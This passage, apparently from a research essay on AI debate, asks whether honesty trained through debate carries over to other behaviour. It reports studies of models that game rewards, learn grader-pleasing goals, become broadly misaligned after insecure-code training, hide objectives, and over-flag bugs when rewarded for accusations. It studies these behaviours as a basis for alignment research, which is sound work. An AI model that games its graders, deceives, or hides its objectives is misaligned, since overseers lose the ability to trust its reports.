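Errors from ignorance are the easiest to manage, because the system may be able to say that it is unsure, and another model may know the answer. Errors that follow the judge's blind spots are harder to correct, because everyone who asks the question gets the same false answer, and a second debate before the same judge will probably end the same way. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes where mistakes would be most serious, which would put the second row nearer to 0 than to 100. They offer no evidence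 for this, and they assume the third row in their main argument.

The system may also err more often than its judge. In one of Lechner and colleagues' artificial problems, cooperating debaters can keep their expected mistakes below nine if every verdict is right, but cannot keep them below 150 if an average of 100 verdicts in 10,000 are wrong. Anyone making a safety case that relies on retraining the system while it is in use would have to show why a real system would do better.

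### Whether trained conduct spreads

To stop the debates altogether, a developer would need a stronger reason to trust the system, such as evidence that practice at giving true answers makes it honest in general. A generally honest system would also be honest in follow-up conversations and about itself, even though the debates never covered either.

Training on narrow tasks can affect behaviour elsewhere, but much of the evidence concerns bad behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) and a related study found that models trained to game their rewards openly also misbehaved more on prompts unlike those in training. The suggested explanation is that the models came to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*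 (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned responses in about 20% of unrelated tests, compared with none before.

These findings matter for debate because the same weights often produce both Alice's answers and Bob's accusations. If Bob learns that false accusations are rewarded, the model could also become somewhat less honest in its direct answers. It might not, because attacking an opponent in a game is less clearly wrong than planting security flaws in someone's code, and a model may treat such attacks as part of the role. Experiments on insecure code can't settle which outcome is more likely.

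How developers describe a task during training also seems to matter. In "inoculation prompting", they tell the model that the conduct the reward favours is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents bad behaviour from spreading, though later work found that undesirable effects can remain. By this reasoning, Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker" may have learned worse habits than the critic they told to attack.

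Højmark and colleagues also cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that training meant to make a model better behaved carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This finding is less favorable to debate, because a debate prompt makes the model very aware of its grader by asking it to convince a judge.

Methods that reward candour directly have had more encouraging results. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. OpenAI trained models to follow their main answer with a separate confession, and rewarded the confession's honesty independently of how well the model had done the task. A model could then admit to cheating without losing the reward for its answer, whereas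 in a debate a confession usually helps the opponent.

This is the best evidence so far that honesty can spread from one kind of question to another. But these researchers trained models to be open about their own behaviour, whereas debate trains them to give answers that survive criticism. Honest reports also don't necessarily mean that the whole system is honest. *Split Personality Training* puts an honest "persona" into a small set of added weights, which developers switch off while the main model answers, so training the persona can't change the main model's behaviour.

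Even when a trained response spreads, it may not be honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty on code by how often a model called buggy programs buggy, so a model that called every program buggy would have got a perfect score. When they raised the reward for exposing bugs to three times the break-even level, two coding models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports training a Qwen model on several sets of honest responses and, as a control, on a general set of instructions and replies not designed to teach honesty. The control also produced high honesty scores, and the researchers suspect that ordinary chat training may itself make models more honest. If a debate-trained model answered plain questions honestly, its earlier chat training might be the reason. To find out, researchers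 would need to compare it with a model that had the same chat training but had never debated.
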